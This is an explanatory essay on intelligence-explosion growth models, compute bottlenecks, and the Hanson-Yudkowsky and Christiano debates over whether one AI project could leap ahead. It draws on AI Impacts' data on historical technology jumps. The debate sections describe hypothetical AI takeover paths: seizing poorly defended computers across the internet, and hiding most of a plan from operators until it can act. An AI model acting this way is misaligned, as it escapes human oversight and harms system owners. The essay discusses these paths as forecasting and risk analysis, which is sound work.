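If a system starts with a score of 1 and each round of improvement adds the square of its current score, its scores run 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after the fifth round, 3,263,442. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity within the time of a single round. The stepwise version never reaches infinity if the rounds have a fixed length, because only a finite number of them fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

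Ord's theorem states when a singularity is possible after all. A system that improves in rounds reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

- The lengths of all its future rounds add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all those rounds add up to infinity.

The first condition allows infinitely many rounds to happen within a limited time, and the second ensures that they carry the system past every level. Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. If the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into a year, and a system that gains just one point per round will reach infinity by the end of that year. If the rounds instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, they shrink too slowly for infinitely many to fit into a limited time. Only about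 12,000 fit into ten years, and even a system that multiplied its ability astronomically in each round would still have finite ability at the end.

Generation times probably cannot shrink towards zero. Ord's examples range from decades, for a successor to today's chip-printing machines, to seconds, for an AI that rewrites the program through which it uses its tools. The quickest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they are likely to run out of gains while the rest stays the same.

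In the standard equation, faster-than-exponential growth always ends in a singularity. A minimum generation time prevents this, however large the gains. Growth that outpaces every exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, such as Kurzweil's double exponential, then becomes the default for a strong feedback loop. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach the same conclusion with a different model, in which any fixed delay before an improvement comes into use rules out a singularity.

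Ord sketches a plausible course of events in which progress starts out exponential at human speed, then accelerates as AI takes over the work and shortens the rounds. When the rounds can't get any shorter, progress settles into a much steeper exponential, then levels off near some limit. The theorem doesn't guarantee a manageable pace, since research that ran ten times faster would bring a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve.

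A few months of data can't show whether a singularity lies ahead, because that depends on the entire future of the loop. If a laboratory's software grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the pattern continues, growth will keep accelerating but the software will still be finite at every future date.

### How large is r?

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They compared the growth of software efficiency in each area with the number of published papers, as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold, but the uncertainty is large. The 90 per cent range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, while the ranges for the other two areas reach down to 0.73 and 0.38.

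Chan and colleagues averaged the figures for the three areas to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency after full automation would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. Starting from the recent pace of one doubling about every four and a half months, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

The λ of 1.40 is a reason to doubt the data, because it would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Ord's version of the equation caps λ at 1 because researchers get in one another's way. The speed of the explosion depends on the gap between λ and β as well as on their ratio. If r stays the same but λ is only 1, the tenfold acceleration takes nearly two years.

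Paper counts are also a poor measure of research effort. Language models rely on residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the research behind these models. Chan and colleagues point to a bias in the other direction, because compute grew quickly over the same years and some gains credited to researchers may have come from, or depended on, larger computers. They also note that a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, in which case smarter AI would add more than the headcount suggests.

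Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's resources. From 2022 to 2025, software efficiency roughly tripled each year, while OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input, with compute weighted at two thirds and staff at one third, gives an r of about 0.96. Whether r is above or below 1 therefore depends on whether one counts papers or a company's resources.

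### Do AI researchers need more compute?

The calculation for full automation assumes that the number of AI researchers can grow without extra compute for their experiments. Ho and Whitfill also consider the case where that compute stays fixed and accounts for two thirds of research output. Only the remaining third then responds to the growing AI workforce, so they divide every estimate of r by three. This lowers the range from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the feedback loop dies out.

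Whether such a correction is right depends on how well clever thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that decade, and the way the companies changed their mix of the two should reveal the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress.

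Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ at 2.58, so AI labour could largely replace experiments and the usual condition for runaway growth, λ greater than β, would apply. For their second estimate, they assumed that researchers must test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones. Each test then takes more compute as those models grow, and σ is about zero. In that case, runaway growth would require ideas to get easier to find as the field advances, which they consider fairly implausible. More efficient software wouldn't help, because it also increases the effective size of the models researchers need to test.

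The data aren't good enough to choose between the two. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. An error in that ratio would do no harm if it were constant, but could badly distort the second result if it changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent.

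Chan and colleagues think runaway growth depends mainly on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs in some cases, and automated researchers might get better at it. But some algorithms, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, bring large gains in large training runs and only fairly small gains in small ones. If most future discoveries are like that, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could accumulate excellent algorithms that it lacks the computing power to use.

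Software progress could accelerate greatly before a compute bottleneck took hold. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson examines the case in which σ is about 0.83, just low enough for compute to become a bottleneck. With equal weight on labour and compute, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30 times. At that peak, a year of progress would take 12 days, and progress would then slow as ideas got harder to find.

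Holding compute fixed would also slow AI progress directly. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a simulation from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes that half of recent progress came from better software and half from more compute. On that assumption, if compute stopped growing, software would have to improve twice as fast to keep AI improving at its present rate.

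### Work that people still have to do

People may keep some research tasks for years after AI has taken over the rest. If people still do a tenth of the work on a project and AI does the rest instantly, the project can finish at most ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this limit in a growth model that separates two effects of better software. Efficiency gains let the same chips do more of the work that AI can already handle, while capability gains reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. When every task is needed, the tasks left to people soon limit the speedup from efficiency gains alone. To raise the maximum speedup from ten times to a hundred, AI must take over nine tenths of the remaining human work.

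Partial automation can therefore sustain an explosion only if the human share keeps shrinking quickly. Chan and colleagues report that Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) found this possible in principle when AI automates both software and hardware research. Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model, an early formal treatment of takeoff, already included gradual automation. The 2026 work adds a general condition for several mutually reinforcing feedback loops.

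Cunningham and colleagues show how feedback loops can combine. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.7, where 1 is enough to sustain acceleration, so it fades on its own. More capable AI also earns money, which can be spent in two ways. It pays for bigger training runs with more data, and for more chips to run experiments and AI researchers. If each use adds 0.2, the total is 1.1 and the acceleration sustains itself. But chip factories take years to build, so the combined loop would run more slowly than a loop made only of software.

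Uneven automation can also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. For example, training a model might involve two processes that each use half of the compute, only one of which AI can improve. Even a thousandfold improvement to that process would cut the total compute needed by just under half. Progress would then stall until somebody improved the other process. Early in a spurt, the figures could look the same as in a lasting explosion.

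### Data and training time

Data is another possible bottleneck. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026), an article from an AI news site, describes how companies get round this in mathematics and programming. An AI can write large numbers of problems, attempt them, and keep only the answers that pass a check. It can also practise in simulated environments billions of times. Biology offers few such shortcuts because feedback comes from slow, costly experiments.

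In most AI research, an AI can change a training program, run it, and see whether the result is better. The loop of AI improving AI could therefore accelerate in software while other abilities lag. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It might eventually spread to other abilities, for example if automated researchers invented a learning method that needs as few examples as people do.

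Training time also limits the loop. The longest training runs now take three months or more, and adding researchers can't speed up a run once it has started. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson argue that runs could become progressively shorter, because better algorithms have repeatedly made training more efficient. But a laboratory can't use the full gain in efficiency both to shorten runs and to improve models. If an algorithm halves the computation that training requires, the laboratory can build an equally capable model in half the time or a better one in the same time.

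Laboratories can also keep improving an existing model without training a new one from scratch, for example by training it further on particular tasks. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how much this can improve a model.

### The case that the loop is too weak

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated the strength of the current loop, in which people still do much of the work. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. They estimated that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must roughly double the laboratory's research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15 per cent.

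The best evidence Cunningham and colleagues had put the actual productivity gain at about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Anthropic's leading models gained 16 points after February 2025, and in a 2026 survey its engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, but they also think the effect of each point is growing.

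Their threshold assumes an r of 1. If Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.9 is right, the threshold falls to between 8 and 13 per cent, and at 8 per cent the observed 9 per cent would already be enough. The conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends heavily on r, which nobody has measured well.

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In a guest post on the blog Noahpinion in September 2026, he estimated that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Part of his evidence is OpenAI's data on how well its models perform its own research. The models succeeded without help on 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate was 80 per cent for tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas extrapolating from benchmarks would have put the task length for that rate at about four hours for GPT-5.6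 Sol. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable.

These figures are better evidence of how close full automation is than of what would follow it, because a low success rate today is compatible with an r of either 0.5 or 2 once humans no longer do the research. Even a model that fails one time in five can be useful to a laboratory that can easily detect the failures and try again.

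Anthropic's figures can also be interpreted in different ways. Naam notes that AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of the company's research tasks but completes none of them autonomously. Chan and colleagues report that the share of work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. The two accounts are consistent only if work under high-level supervision doesn't count as autonomous.

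*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by the blogger Noah Smith, summarises the wider dispute. Naam argued that diminishing returns would make further acceleration exponentially more expensive, and that progress had shown no sign of speeding up. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee, cites a later estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks.

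Smith reports a related argument from the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They conclude from their own model of the loop that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but still possible, because the standard equation allows runaway growth with a positive β as long as λ is larger. The rising cost may also partly reflect the choice of units. On a scale where every doubling of efficiency adds the same number of points, each new point takes a bigger absolute improvement than the last, even if research is going as well as ever.

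Some philosophers reject the growth assumption earlier in the argument. They argue that decades of exponential improvement in chips did not bring exponential growth in intelligence, so a runaway increase in some input to AI need not do so either. The standard equation is open to this objection because A measures efficiency, not intelligence. Ord calls the process it describes an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Defenders can answer that AI systems doing research would try to make their successors smarter as well as more efficient, so the equation may underestimate their effect. But nobody knows how much a given gain in intelligence would add to research.

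Much of the gap between the estimates comes from different assumptions about automation and compute. The table puts the estimates on one scale, where 1 is the point at which the loop sustains itself.

| Estimate | Automation | Main evidence | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, papers | Full, compute not limiting | Published papers | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Ho and Whitfill, company resources | Full, compute not limiting | OpenAI's staff and compute | About 0.96 |
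| Ho and Whitfill, papers with compute fixed | Full, compute limiting | Published papers and spending on compute | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Partial, as in 2025–26 | Benchmarks and engineers' own estimates | About 0.6 |
| Naam | Judged from current systems | Performance data up to mid-2026 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

The highest and lowest figures could both be correct, since one describes a fully automated laboratory with all the compute it needs and the other uses evidence from laboratories that still depend on people. Parker Whitfill helped produce the first four estimates, which fall on both sides of the threshold. The most useful missing facts, which only the companies have, are how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, and how much progress they would lose if compute stopped growing.

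### Runaway growth without a jump

A runaway loop can be as smooth as von Foerster's population curve. In the case with λ at 0.8, software efficiency becomes infinite after 2.7 years. The first doubling takes six months and the second takes 4.9, a reduction of about five weeks. Each later doubling is shorter than the one before it by less than that. One week before the end, software is doubling every 1.3 days, but the doubling time has fallen by the same 19 per cent at every step.

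The switch to automated research could change the speed more abruptly. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's compute could already run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. Leading companies now employ thousands of people. With λ at 0.6, a thousandfold larger workforce would make progress 63 times faster, cutting the doubling time from four and a half months to about two days. If that happened overnight, the curve would bend sharply, though software would still start from the level it had reached the day before. But even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, as Ho and Whitfill point out. Experiments take time and automation arrives task by task, so the real bend would probably be gentler.

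A single invention would have to improve software enormously to cause a jump. At the recent pace, an invention that made software ten times more efficient would bring 15 months of progress at once. AI Impacts counts ten years of progress at once as a moderate jump, which would require an invention that made software about 100 million times more efficient. The growth equation gives no reason to think such inventions are more likely, because it describes the average rate of progress, not the size of individual steps.

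Li and colleagues model each improvement as a separate step that arrives at a random time. In their formulas, with Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β, the singularity arrives after 17 months on average if each improvement adds 10 per cent to software quality, with a typical error of a little over two months. If each improvement doubles the quality, the average is 19 months and the typical error is seven. A loop with the same λ and β can therefore be fairly smooth and predictable or lumpy and hard to forecast, depending on the size of each improvement.

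Long training runs could make the steps between models larger. In Ord's theorem, a minimum generation time rules out a singularity, but it also means that improvements accumulate between one model and the next. If research ran ten times faster than it does today, and training a new model still took three months, each model would arrive with two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

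## Could one project leap far ahead of all the others?

The growth equations describe how fast AI software improves, but not who gets the improvements. The feedback loop might run inside one project, which would then get far ahead of everyone else, or across a whole industry whose members copy and sell one another's advances. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on a shared blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is their word for an AI that rapidly improves itself to overwhelming power.

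Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected AI to change the world quickly. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) cites a forecast by Hanson in which the world economy doubles in between a month and a year. They disagreed about whether a single AI could go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

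### Yudkowsky's case for a local leap

Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect a leap and thought any of them might be enough. One is that AI may lack a single important insight. Chimpanzees and humans share about 95 per cent of their DNA and most of their brain anatomy, but only humans build spacecraft. A mind might become far more powerful when somebody adds "the last gear". Yudkowsky called the comparison with chimpanzees light evidence, because the two species have been separate long enough to accumulate many small changes.

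Another reason is the critical threshold in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction. In December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team in Chicago stacked bricks of uranium and graphite, and gradually pulled out a rod that absorbed neutrons. At first, the neutron level rose and then levelled off after each pull. Once each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down. The doubling took that long only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the pile had reached 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

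More hardware might push an AI over such a threshold, as adding uranium does to a nuclear pile. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it already has in mind. The AI then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents many computers. If ten thousand times more computing power made it only ten times faster, the fifty years would shrink to five. Each later improvement would also run on all the new hardware, which would make it more likely to lead to another.

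To explain why the gains would stay in one place, Yudkowsky pointed out that the AI programs of 2008 shared very little. Developers exchanged data, but almost never what their programs had learned from it. Two AIs with different designs would store the same lesson in incompatible forms, and a change to one program's code would be useless in another's. It would be much easier for an AI to improve itself than to sell the improvement.

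He later compared two cases from outside computing. China's economy was growing at about 8 per cent a year and Australia's at 3 per cent, because China could cheaply import knowledge that already existed elsewhere. Early humans, by contrast, kept pulling further ahead of chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzees. Yudkowsky described what each pattern would look like for AI:

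| | One project pulls away | Gains spread widely |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | Too different to exchange improvements | Similar enough to trade code and knowledge |
| Research | Mostly secret | Mostly published or sold |
| Leading projects | Few | Many |
| Source of each AI's gains | Mainly its own work on itself | Mainly the rest of the world |
| Leader's margin | Grows until nobody can catch up | Stays small |

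The point about incompatible designs has weakened over time. Most leading developers now build on the transformer, so a training method that works for one will often work for another. Yudkowsky had already partly conceded this in 2013, when he noted that chess programs improved faster once their developers shared code openly. He still expected a single winner, mainly because he thought the returns to self-improvement would be very large.

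### Hanson's case for many small steps

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools that improve one another, and to keep the results secret until it can take over most of the world's industries. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who set out a plan in 1962 for computer tools that would improve one another. Six years later his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team did not become radically productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones come from a big community of builders and users.

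Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was limited because better tools did not give the team better brains, and that an AI that rewrites its own code would not have this limitation.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead grows if winning once makes it easier to win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if information leaks, or if competitors share technical standards or buy from one another. He added that the best competitor is less far ahead of the second best when there are more competitors.

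This last condition matters for centralisation. If the quality of projects follows a bell curve, the best of two projects leads the other by 1.13 standard deviations on average. With ten projects, the average gap between first and second is only 0.54. But if most projects achieve little and a rare breakthrough far exceeds the rest, adding competitors can widen the gap. So how much a smaller field would help the leader depends partly on how uneven innovation is.

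Hanson calls this unevenness "lumpiness". Innovation is lumpy if most of its value comes from a few big advances. He argues that research on innovation overwhelmingly finds that most of the value comes from many small ones. He also thinks one project could leap far ahead only with an advance that is both unusually large and unusually general. A small team with a secret idea can transform one product, such as a program that plays Go, but a nation's output depends on so many products that no single idea changes it much. Hanson thinks an AGI's range of abilities would resemble a nation's economy more than a firm's product.

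Yudkowsky thought some large, general insights remained undiscovered. He pointed out that people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, which suggests a common source of ability. Hanson answered that clever people don't appear to have a feature of brain design that others lack. He attributed humanity's lead over chimpanzees to culture. Language let people accumulate one another's discoveries, and culture brings little benefit until it has enough support. This explanation also includes a threshold, but a population that shares knowledge crosses it, and no individual brain has to leap ahead.

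The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the 2011 debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it, when many more people were undecided. Hanson remarked that contrarians usually win such debates.

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson (2019) compared the fear of one dominant AI to Marx and Engels's prediction that a monopolist would take over each industry. Most firms have not grown without limit, because buying something from a specialist is often cheaper than making it in-house. The engineer Eric Drexler similarly argues that many narrow AI services, often from separate companies, can together do everything a general AI could.

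Critics of Drexler reply that in vision and language, single systems trained on the whole task have beaten systems assembled from parts. Large, general AIs may be more efficient, but that alone would not put one company far ahead, because several companies can each build one. Hanson noted in *Foom Update* that the best new AI systems were not much better than the second and third best. He also wrote that they did almost no self-improvement, but that is out of date now that AI does a growing share of the work at leading laboratories.

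### The citation test

In 2017, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying human games and overtook earlier programs that had studied them. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that AI progress is lumpy. Hanson replied that one large earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often large earthquakes happen, though two in a row might.

In 2018 Hanson proposed using citation data to settle whether AI advances in unusually large lumps. Important papers tend to collect more citations, so if it does, a few AI papers should take an unusually large share of the field's citations. To compare fields fairly, researchers divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, so a paper with a score of 10 has ten times the average number of citations.

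After this adjustment, most disciplines follow nearly the same curve. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that citations are about equally uneven in every field, and that the most cited papers receive a fairly small share of the total. He accepted that AlphaGo was a lump, but thought it was in line with seventy years of computer science.

The result is only weak evidence against the idea that AI is exceptional. Hanson pointed out that citations might depend on a paper's rank in its field and not on the size of the advance, though he thought this unlikely. If they did, the curves would match even if one field moved in leaps and another in tiny steps, because every field has a best paper, a tenth best and so on. Citation data also leave out breakthroughs that companies keep secret. Finally, they describe the usual pattern, whereas a local leap needs only one exception.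 Hanson accepts that exceptions happen, such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans.

### Does a slightly worse version always come first?

In 2018, Paul Christiano made a different argument for gradual progress. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, and a slightly worse AGI would still have an enormous effect, so he expected the world to feel that effect before anyone built the full version.

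Christiano defines a slow takeoff by a forecast that world output will double over four years before it first doubles in one. Output now grows roughly 3 per cent a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one requires 100 per cent. AI Impacts quotes a further condition, that an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. In a slow takeoff, growth would have to stay at intermediate levels long enough for people to notice.

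Christiano argues that competition for profit makes large leaps in AI capability unlikely. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, somebody could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that could transform the world but not take it over, and collected six months of vast profits. Leaps can still happen where few people are trying, which is how Christiano explains AlphaGo. He expected fewer such surprises once investment in AI reached hundreds of billions of dollars, as it now has.

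The argument also limits how far one project can get ahead. If something nearly as good always exists a few months earlier, it may well belong to a rival. The leader would then be only a few months ahead, which would be a large lead only if progress had become very fast.

Yudkowsky answered in 2021 that an earlier version can contain nearly all of the technology but have almost none of the effect. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95 per cent of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain, but they can't travel a tenth of the way to the Moon. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of a plan from its operators would have good reason to wait, while one that could hide all of it could act. Each of these jumps in effect could follow from smooth progress in the underlying technology.

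Yudkowsky also rejected world output as a measure. Regulators might take years to approve self-driving cars or houses built by AI, so output could remain on trend until an AI no longer needed anyone's permission. He expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly killed everyone.

Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so small changes could produce large gains in those neglected abilities. The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales jump. AI companies want their systems to be useful, so they are unlikely to overlook a small change that would make them ten times more useful.

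Companies would certainly make such a change if they knew of it, but they might not discover it early, however much they want to. Yudkowsky's remaining point is that such changes must exist, because evolution found a modest set of them that made a mind far more general, even though it searches blindly. The post's author was still persuaded to give the chimpanzee comparison less weight, and thought that anyone who predicts a sudden jump after a long period of gradual progress needs specific evidence for it.

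Such evidence is hard to get in advance, because both men expected steady growth until shortly before the end. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave his version of events a 69 per cent chance, about four points lower than before the debate. The two men eventually found one question to bet on, which was whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky thought this somewhat more likely than Christiano did. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores within days of each other. This slightly favours Yudkowsky on speed, but two companies reaching that level together does not fit a local leap.

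### When the software comes last

Hardware could make a late insight much more powerful. Yudkowsky noted that the brains of human ancestors grew about fivefold over five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg developed the idea of a hardware overhang in 2010, calling it a software-limited singularity. If hardware is the last thing missing, the first human-level AIs will be expensive and few, and their numbers will grow only as chips get cheaper. If software is the last thing missing, the overhang grows for as long as the software is delayed. If the necessary chips exist twenty years before the software does, and the price of computing halves every two years, the same money will run about a thousand times as many AIs as it would have at the start. A harder software problem would therefore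 delay AI but make its arrival more abrupt.

Today's language models leave less hardware idle because companies already train and run them on the largest clusters they can afford. A new kind of AI that needed much less computing power would create a surplus of hardware, since the data centres built for language models could run it immediately.

The researcher Steven Byrnes defended such a scenario in 2025. He doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence, and thinks the human cortex uses a fairly simple learning method that AI researchers have yet to find. He guessed that once a system based on this method did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take only about 0 to 30 more person-years of research. A small team could do that much work before anyone else understood what it had found.

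Byrnes's scenario includes the kind of large and general advance that Hanson says is needed, but nobody has found the method, and the argument that it exists relies mostly on the example of the human brain. Rivals would also have little work to do to catch up. A laboratory with 300 suitable researchers could do 30 person-years of work in about five weeks, if it learned the main idea and the work could be split up. The first team would stay ahead only if it kept the idea secret, or if its AI could do something decisive within those weeks.

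### A decisive lead without a jump

Smooth progress can also produce a large lead if it is fast enough. Suppose one project always stays exactly a week ahead of its nearest rival, and neither makes a sudden jump. If software efficiency doubles every four and a half months, the leader's software is about 4 per cent more efficient than the rival's. If efficiency doubles every day, the leader's software is 128 times as efficient.

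Kokotajlo (2019) applied similar reasoning to world politics in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. A country with 1939 technology might have been able to dominate the world of 1910, a lead of about thirty years. If AI made technological progress ten to a hundred times faster than in the industrial era, the equivalent lead would be between three years and about four months. Leads of that length are common in technology. The historical comparison is shaky, though, because Germany in 1939 depended on trade and infrastructure that did not exist in 1910.

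Within months, Kokotajlo concluded that a key part of the argument was wrong. He came to think that if many projects share in the takeoff, a strong automatic force works against any of them gaining a decisive strategic advantage, though he still considered such an advantage possible.

Faster progress alone may not put one project far ahead. Suppose a takeoff brings as much progress as a hundred years at the old rate. The leader makes a tenth of all the advances and keeps them secret, while everyone else publishes. The leader ends up with all hundred years' worth of progress and its rivals with ninety, so it is ten years ahead at the old rate, whether the takeoff lasted a decade or a year. If the leader makes two thirds of the advances, it finishes 67 years ahead. To gain the thirty-year lead in Kokotajlo's comparison, it would have to make 30 per cent of the world's advances and keep them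 perfectly secret. The original argument held the lead fixed in calendar time, but rivals that also speed up can copy advances and catch up sooner.

Even a large lead is decisive only if its holder can and will use it in time. The Astral Codex Ten post *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that superintelligence would be decisive in the way nuclear weapons were, and that whoever had it first would have a strong incentive to use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. According to the post, John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947, but the American government let the advantage lapse.

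Fast progress can cause concentration as well as result from it. Yudkowsky gives an extreme case, which he doesn't consider plausible, in which a simple trick produces superintelligence five seconds after someone discovers it. Rivals are unlikely to find the same trick in that time, and the discoverer gains more by using it than by selling it. Very high returns to self-improvement would therefore leave one winner even in a crowded and open field. With lower returns, a leader could still use its early profits to buy more chips and make a growing share of the advances.

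Yudkowsky also thought the outcome might be close enough for policy to decide it. In that case, the number of projects and how much they publish would matter a great deal. Merging several laboratories into one secret project could raise its share of the world's advances from a tenth to two thirds. By the arithmetic above, that would be enough for a lead of decades, even if AI progress never sped up or jumped.

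## How often has technology jumped, and who made the jumps?

Hanson and Christiano both argued for gradual progress partly from how technology usually develops, so the history of technology can be used to test their arguments. AI Impacts spent about five years looking for jumps, and by 2020 it had found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. The best known is the atomic bomb, which people often cite as proof that one secret state project can get far ahead of everyone else. Private companies and competing teams made several of the other jumps.

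### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggested examples of sudden progress. It asked people on Facebook and Quora, offered a cash reward on its website, and searched the internet for images of graphs with abrupt rises. For each example it pursued, it looked for a measure with historical data, such as the weight of cotton one worker could clean in a day.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to book prices. It found at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress in 20 of the trends. There were 88 such jumps in all, and 39 of them exceeded a century of progress.

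Many of these jumps came from sparse data. The figures for book production, for example, are fifty or a hundred years apart, so a point can easily land a century ahead of the trend by chance. After AI Impacts excluded such cases, 12 of the 38 trends (32 per cent) had a jump of more than a century that clearly broke with the earlier trend. Ten events caused all of these jumps. On average, the jumps made up 14 per cent of the total progress in a trend.

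Famous inventions often failed the test. Penicillin caused no jump in American deaths from syphilis. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was only 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, and the data are doubtful. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in either of the two AI trends, which were the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in an image-recognition contest. It had only two years of earlier results to compare with those of AlexNet, the program that won the contest in 2012.

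### What the 32 per cent leaves open

AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the 32 per cent is not the chance that an ordinary technology will jump. AI Impacts describes its figures as a loose upper bound.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps, and judged that 12 of them (24 per cent) had made a big jump. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 out of 50, or 8 per cent.

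Sempere relied mostly on each technology's Wikipedia entry, so someone else might count differently. He and AI Impacts disagree even about the printing press. Sempere counts the steep fall in book prices after its invention as a jump. AI Impacts doesn't, because prices seem to have fallen about as steeply not long before, when paper replaced parchment. A member of the AI Impacts team also pointed out that some entries on the list, such as robotics, cover whole fields, and a broad field has more chances to produce a jump.

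Both methods give a given technology roughly a 0.1 per cent chance per year of a large, clear jump, or about 1 per cent per decade. Sempere raised his estimate for AI to a 30 per cent chance of such a jump at some point, but said he had no principled way to make the adjustment.

AI Impacts had earlier called the base rate of jumps "extremely low". Grace (2020) concluded in *Discontinuous progress in history* that jumps were more common than the team had thought, though still not very common. Hanson's picture of many small steps therefore holds for most of the progress that AI Impacts measured, with occasional large exceptions.

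### Steady progress that crosses a threshold

Until 1919, the fastest way across the Atlantic was by passenger liner. That year the British airmen John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber across in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the best liner. At the previous rate of progress, that gain would have taken 351 years. They were competing with several other crews for a prize from the *Daily Mail*.

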